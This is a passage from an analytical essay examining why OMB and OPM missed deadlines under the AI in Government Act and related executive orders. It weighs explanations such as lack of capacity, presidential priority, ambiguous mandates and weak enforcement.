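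The authors collected no data on budgets or staffing at the offices they assessed, and inferred the causes from the results. In the white paper, they took the widespread failure to carry out the three instruments as a sign of "a resource shortage, a leadership vacuum, and a capacity gap". Capacity here means an agency's ability to do its job with the staff, expertise, money and management it has. They suggested that agencies might see these duties as "unfunded mandates", orders that come without money to carry them out, and treat them as a checklist. They asked Congress to pay for technical experts and asked the White House and senior agency officials to provide direction.

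In the 2023 paper, Lawrence and colleagues also named ambiguous instructions as a cause. If an order is unclear about whom it covers, each agency has to spend time working out whether it must comply. They recommended that future mandates specify which agencies and sub-agencies they cover, what counts as AI, and what it means when an agency publishes nothing.

They also cited research on bureaucratic capacity by Bolton, Potter and Thrower, who analysed 22,000 regulations that went through OMB's regulatory review office. The study found that vacant leadership posts, too few staff and heavy workloads made it harder for presidents to advance their priority rules. It is the most relevant study the authors cite because it concerns OMB itself, although reviewing other agencies' regulations is different work from writing guidance on AI. On expertise, the authors cited an estimate that less than 2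 percent of new machine-learning PhDs went into government in 2020, while 60 percent went into industry.

The argument's weakness is that it can become circular. If a missed deadline is evidence of low capacity, and low capacity explains the missed deadline, then every missed deadline confirms the theory. Lawrence and her co-authors were partly aware of this. They did not rule out other explanations, and they recommended more money only "if bureaucratic capacity is to blame". They were less cautious in their conclusion, where they wrote that the findings "strongly suggest" a shortage of resources, leadership and capacity all at once.

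### Money

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, attributed about $1 million of its $2 million annual estimate to running a website and most of the rest to four or five new employees at the AI centre. The breakdown is in a letter that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs printed in its report.

That leaves almost nothing for OMB's memorandum or OPM's workforce tasks. The estimate mentions both but gives no separate cost for either. (It also names the White House science office, not OMB, as the issuer of the guidance.) The budget office apparently assumed existing staff would do the work. If it was right, the lack of new money explains little of the delay, because the missed deadlines were for tasks that would cost little.

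Lawrence could reply that staff time has a cost even when nobody has estimated it, because an official who receives a new duty and no new colleagues has to postpone something else. That is reasonable, but it changes the explanation from a lack of capacity to a choice of priorities. With sums this small, the delay depended mostly on what OMB and OPM chose to postpone.

Money and staff probably matter more to agencies trying to use AI than to the offices that write the rules. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* lists limited workforce capacity and funding problems among the obstacles to adoption, along with procurement difficulties, a risk-averse culture and low public trust. Staffing may since have become a bigger problem. Alms (2025) reported that hundreds of thousands of government employees left in 2025, including AI experts hired under President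 Biden. Those departures could make it harder for agencies to carry out their plans under the Act, but they happened too late to explain the original delays.

### The reasons OMB and OPM gave

OMB gave no reason for its delay. Jason Miller, its deputy director for management, replied to GAO's draft report in a letter dated 9 November 2023, which GAO reproduced in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). He wrote that OMB was "actively working to fulfill its statutory obligations" and did not blame a lack of staff, money or expertise. Most of his letter concerned Executive Order 14110, which Biden had signed ten days earlier.

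OPM was more forthcoming. Its mention of "competing legislative priorities" is the closest either office came to the paper's explanation, since it implies that OPM had more duties than it could handle at once. But more money or staff would not have answered OPM's main objection to an occupational series, which was that AI work is spread across many occupations. The longest delay under the Act therefore happened at least partly because OPM disagreed with what Congress had told it to do, a cause the paper does not consider.

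OPM also said in its reply to GAO that on 20 June 2023, almost a year after the deadline, it had asked 24 agencies how many of their employees did AI work. Twenty-three answered, reporting AI work in 84 occupations. OPM used the answers to estimate needs for fiscal years 2025 and 2028, and told GAO before the end of 2023 that it had finished.

Once OPM asked for the data, the headcount and forecasts took less than six months. A staff shortage might have delayed the start, but OPM was clearly able to do the work. However, OPM itself called the forecasts "extremely premature", because agencies had not yet settled which occupations did AI work and the numbers would change dramatically once they did.

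Ho offered a different explanation in February 2024, telling Nextgov/FCW that OPM's "puzzling delays and lack of transparency" under the Act reflected "big structural challenges in federal hiring". He praised OPM's recent steps to speed up AI hiring, but warned that the White House's AI "talent surge" could become a "talent blip" without a forecast and an occupational series.

His warning that the missing job series could hamper hiring is more convincing than his suggestion that hiring problems delayed the series. Low pay and complicated procedures make it hard for agencies to recruit AI specialists, but OPM did not have to recruit specialists across the government to define a job category.

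The Defense Department's experience also suggests that OPM's task was difficult even for a well-funded organisation. GAO reported in December 2023 that the department had not finished defining and identifying its own AI workforce, had put nobody in charge of the remaining steps and had no timetable for them. Representative Mace held the department up as a better example than OPM at her January 2024 hearing, but it had still not fixed these problems by August 2024, according to GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024).

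### Presidential priority

That 2024 report mainly covered Executive Order 14110, which comes closest to testing the leadership explanation. The order contained more than 100 requirements. GAO selected 13 that were due by the end of March 2024, affected AI management or hiring across the government, and had clear deliverables. It found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 by June 2024. The agencies responsible included OMB, OPM and GSA, to which Congress had given the Act's main duties.

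OMB's memorandum is the best case to compare, because one document answered both the Act and the order. Under the order OMB had 150 days, and it issued M-24-10 on the 150th. OMB's earlier memorandum on regulating AI is a useful third case:

| Source of the duty | OMB's memorandum | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 order | M-21-06, November 2020 | About 16 months |
| The Act | M-24-10, March 2024 | 30 months |
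| Executive Order 14110 | M-24-10, March 2024 | None |

The delay under the 2019 order shows that a president's signature is not enough to prevent delay. In 2023 the White House also followed up. On 17 November it convened a task force on AI hiring, which met weekly at first and monthly from February 2024. A new White House AI Council of top officials from many agencies met every four to six weeks. The Act created no comparable body to monitor its deadlines.

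OMB acted quickly again in 2025, when it replaced M-24-10 within three months of President Trump's return to office. It was revising an existing document, which is easier than writing a new one, but the speed makes it hard to argue that OMB lacked the ability to write AI guidance.

The comparison warrants caution, partly because OMB had already begun work on the guidance when Biden signed the order. The White House had announced in May 2023 that a draft would appear that summer, as Lawrence and colleagues mention in a footnote, and OMB published it two days after the order. The 150 days therefore cover only the final part of the work. Public interest in AI had also grown enormously since the Act's deadlines passed, following the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. That interest may have made the president care more about AI, and may also have motivated officials directly.

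Capacity and priority increased at the same time. On 29 December 2023, OPM allowed agencies to use faster hiring procedures for AI-related jobs. OMB officials later told the auditors that more than 150 people had been hired into AI and related roles since the order, according to Government Executive's *Agencies have met all AI mandates for management and talent, watchdog says*. The new employees could have helped with later duties, but their hiring cannot explain the draft memorandum, because OMB published it eight weeks before the new hiring rules.

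The perfect score is also less impressive than it looks. One of the 13 duties required a board that funds technology projects to "consider" favouring AI, and GSA officials told GAO that the board had considered this verbally at two meetings. For another, the auditors credited OMB for AI inventory instructions issued in early 2023, before the order existed, although the updated version was still a draft. GSA published a framework for approving AI cloud services on 27 June 2024, five months late, although the White House had announced in January that agencies had met all of the order's 90-day requirements.

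The choice of duties with clear deliverables probably raised the score too, but it explains less of the contrast with the Act. The Act also required clear deliverables, including a memorandum, an occupational series and a set of forecasts, and Congress had set dates for all of them.

Lawrence and colleagues knew of several agencies that published AI inventories after the white paper came out. All but one were subject to the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990, which strengthened OMB's authority over agencies' finances. Lawrence and colleagues suggested that this could show the importance of White House pressure. It could equally show the importance of capacity, because the act covers the government's 24 major agencies, which tend to have more staff. Congress had also written the inventory requirement into law three days after the white paper appeared.

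### Ambiguous instructions

Ambiguity is a good explanation for some of the failures under the two orders. The 2019 order required AI plans from certain "implementing agencies" but left a White House committee to decide which agencies qualified. Lawrence and her coauthors asked a committee member and received no answer. When GAO investigated, the White House science office said 14 of the 23 agencies under review qualified. But the office had no record of notifying them, and some were unaware that they were on the list.

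The Act was much clearer about who had to comply and how. Congress had already done much of what the authors recommended for future mandates, and the Act still had the worst record of the three instruments. (Most of the clearer wording concerned the agency plans, so it could not help until OMB had issued its memorandum.)

OPM's tasks were somewhat ambiguous because the Act did not define an AI position. A statistician who occasionally trains a model might count at one agency and not at another. But Congress had told OPM to start by identifying the skills that AI positions require, which was a way to settle the definition, and OPM finished that step a year late. The ambiguity could explain why the count was difficult, but not why OPM waited until June 2023 to ask agencies for the numbers.

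The explanation hardly applies to OMB. Officials might have disagreed about what good guidance would contain, but the Act clearly stated that OMB had to issue it and when.

### Other explanations

Lawrence and colleagues acknowledged three other possibilities, one of which is that agencies with many tasks and several overseers neglect duties that nobody enforces. This fits the Act well, since there was no penalty for lateness and Congress had dropped the yearly report on the AI centre. The plan that OPM had to send to two congressional committees had the shortest delay of any duty with a deadline, perhaps because someone outside the executive branch was due to receive it. OPM also requested its headcount data while GAO was conducting its audit. Both facts are what one would expect if scrutiny reduced delays, but neither proves that it did.

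This explanation overlaps with the one about leadership. Executive Order 14110 imposed no fines either, but officials had a strong reason to finish their work because they had to report to a White House task force every week.

The second possibility is that agencies ignore duties far from their core work. This may apply to a small commission that has to write an AI plan, but it doesn't fit OMB and OPM well, because issuing guidance and classifying jobs are central to their work. Lawrence and her coauthors give an example from the AI inventories. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which studies weather and the oceans, reported 36 of the Commerce Department's 49 AI uses. They suggest that it may have wanted to show why it needed more funding for AI.

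Finally, agencies may put less effort into a policy they do not expect to last. President Trump issued the 2020 order after losing the election, so officials could reasonably have expected his successor to drop it. He signed the Act the same month, but a new president cannot revoke a statute.

A more plausible variation on this idea for the Act is that Biden's officials, who inherited the deadlines from an earlier Congress and a president of the other party, may have seen little reason to put them ahead of their own plans. The authors' ratings are consistent with this. Agencies had implemented a much larger share of the 2019 order, which the Trump administration had almost two years to carry out, than of the 2020 order, which it left almost entirely to its successor. But the Act and two orders are too few to establish a pattern, and the authors could not determine the status of most of the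 2020 order's duties.

### Missed deadlines in other fields

Federal agencies may miss deadlines in every field, in which case the delays under the Act would not be evidence of a problem particular to AI. Lawrence and colleagues replied, "Perhaps that is so", and pointed out that few studies outside AI are directly comparable. They named one exception, a 2021 GAO review of a law on open government data, but they did not compare its results with their own, and a single law cannot establish a normal rate of delay.

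They added that weak capacity matters in AI whatever happens elsewhere, because the stakes are high. This is a fair defence of their concern, but it does not help identify the cause. If OMB is usually two years late with guidance that Congress requires, general overload and weak enforcement would be enough to explain this case, without a shortage of machine-learning experts. If its AI guidance was unusually late, a lack of expertise becomes a more likely cause. A better test would compare OMB's delays across many subjects over the same years, separating the duties that a president had also ordered from those that came from Congress alone.

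There is some sign that OPM's problem extends beyond AI. The Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) calls it a "perpetual challenge" for federal agencies to identify their talent needs, and reports that Congress receives too little information on occupations, hiring problems and skills gaps. It found the lack of information especially serious for technical staff, but not limited to them. OPM would probably have had trouble forecasting the government's needs in many other occupations, even without the difficulty of defining AI work.
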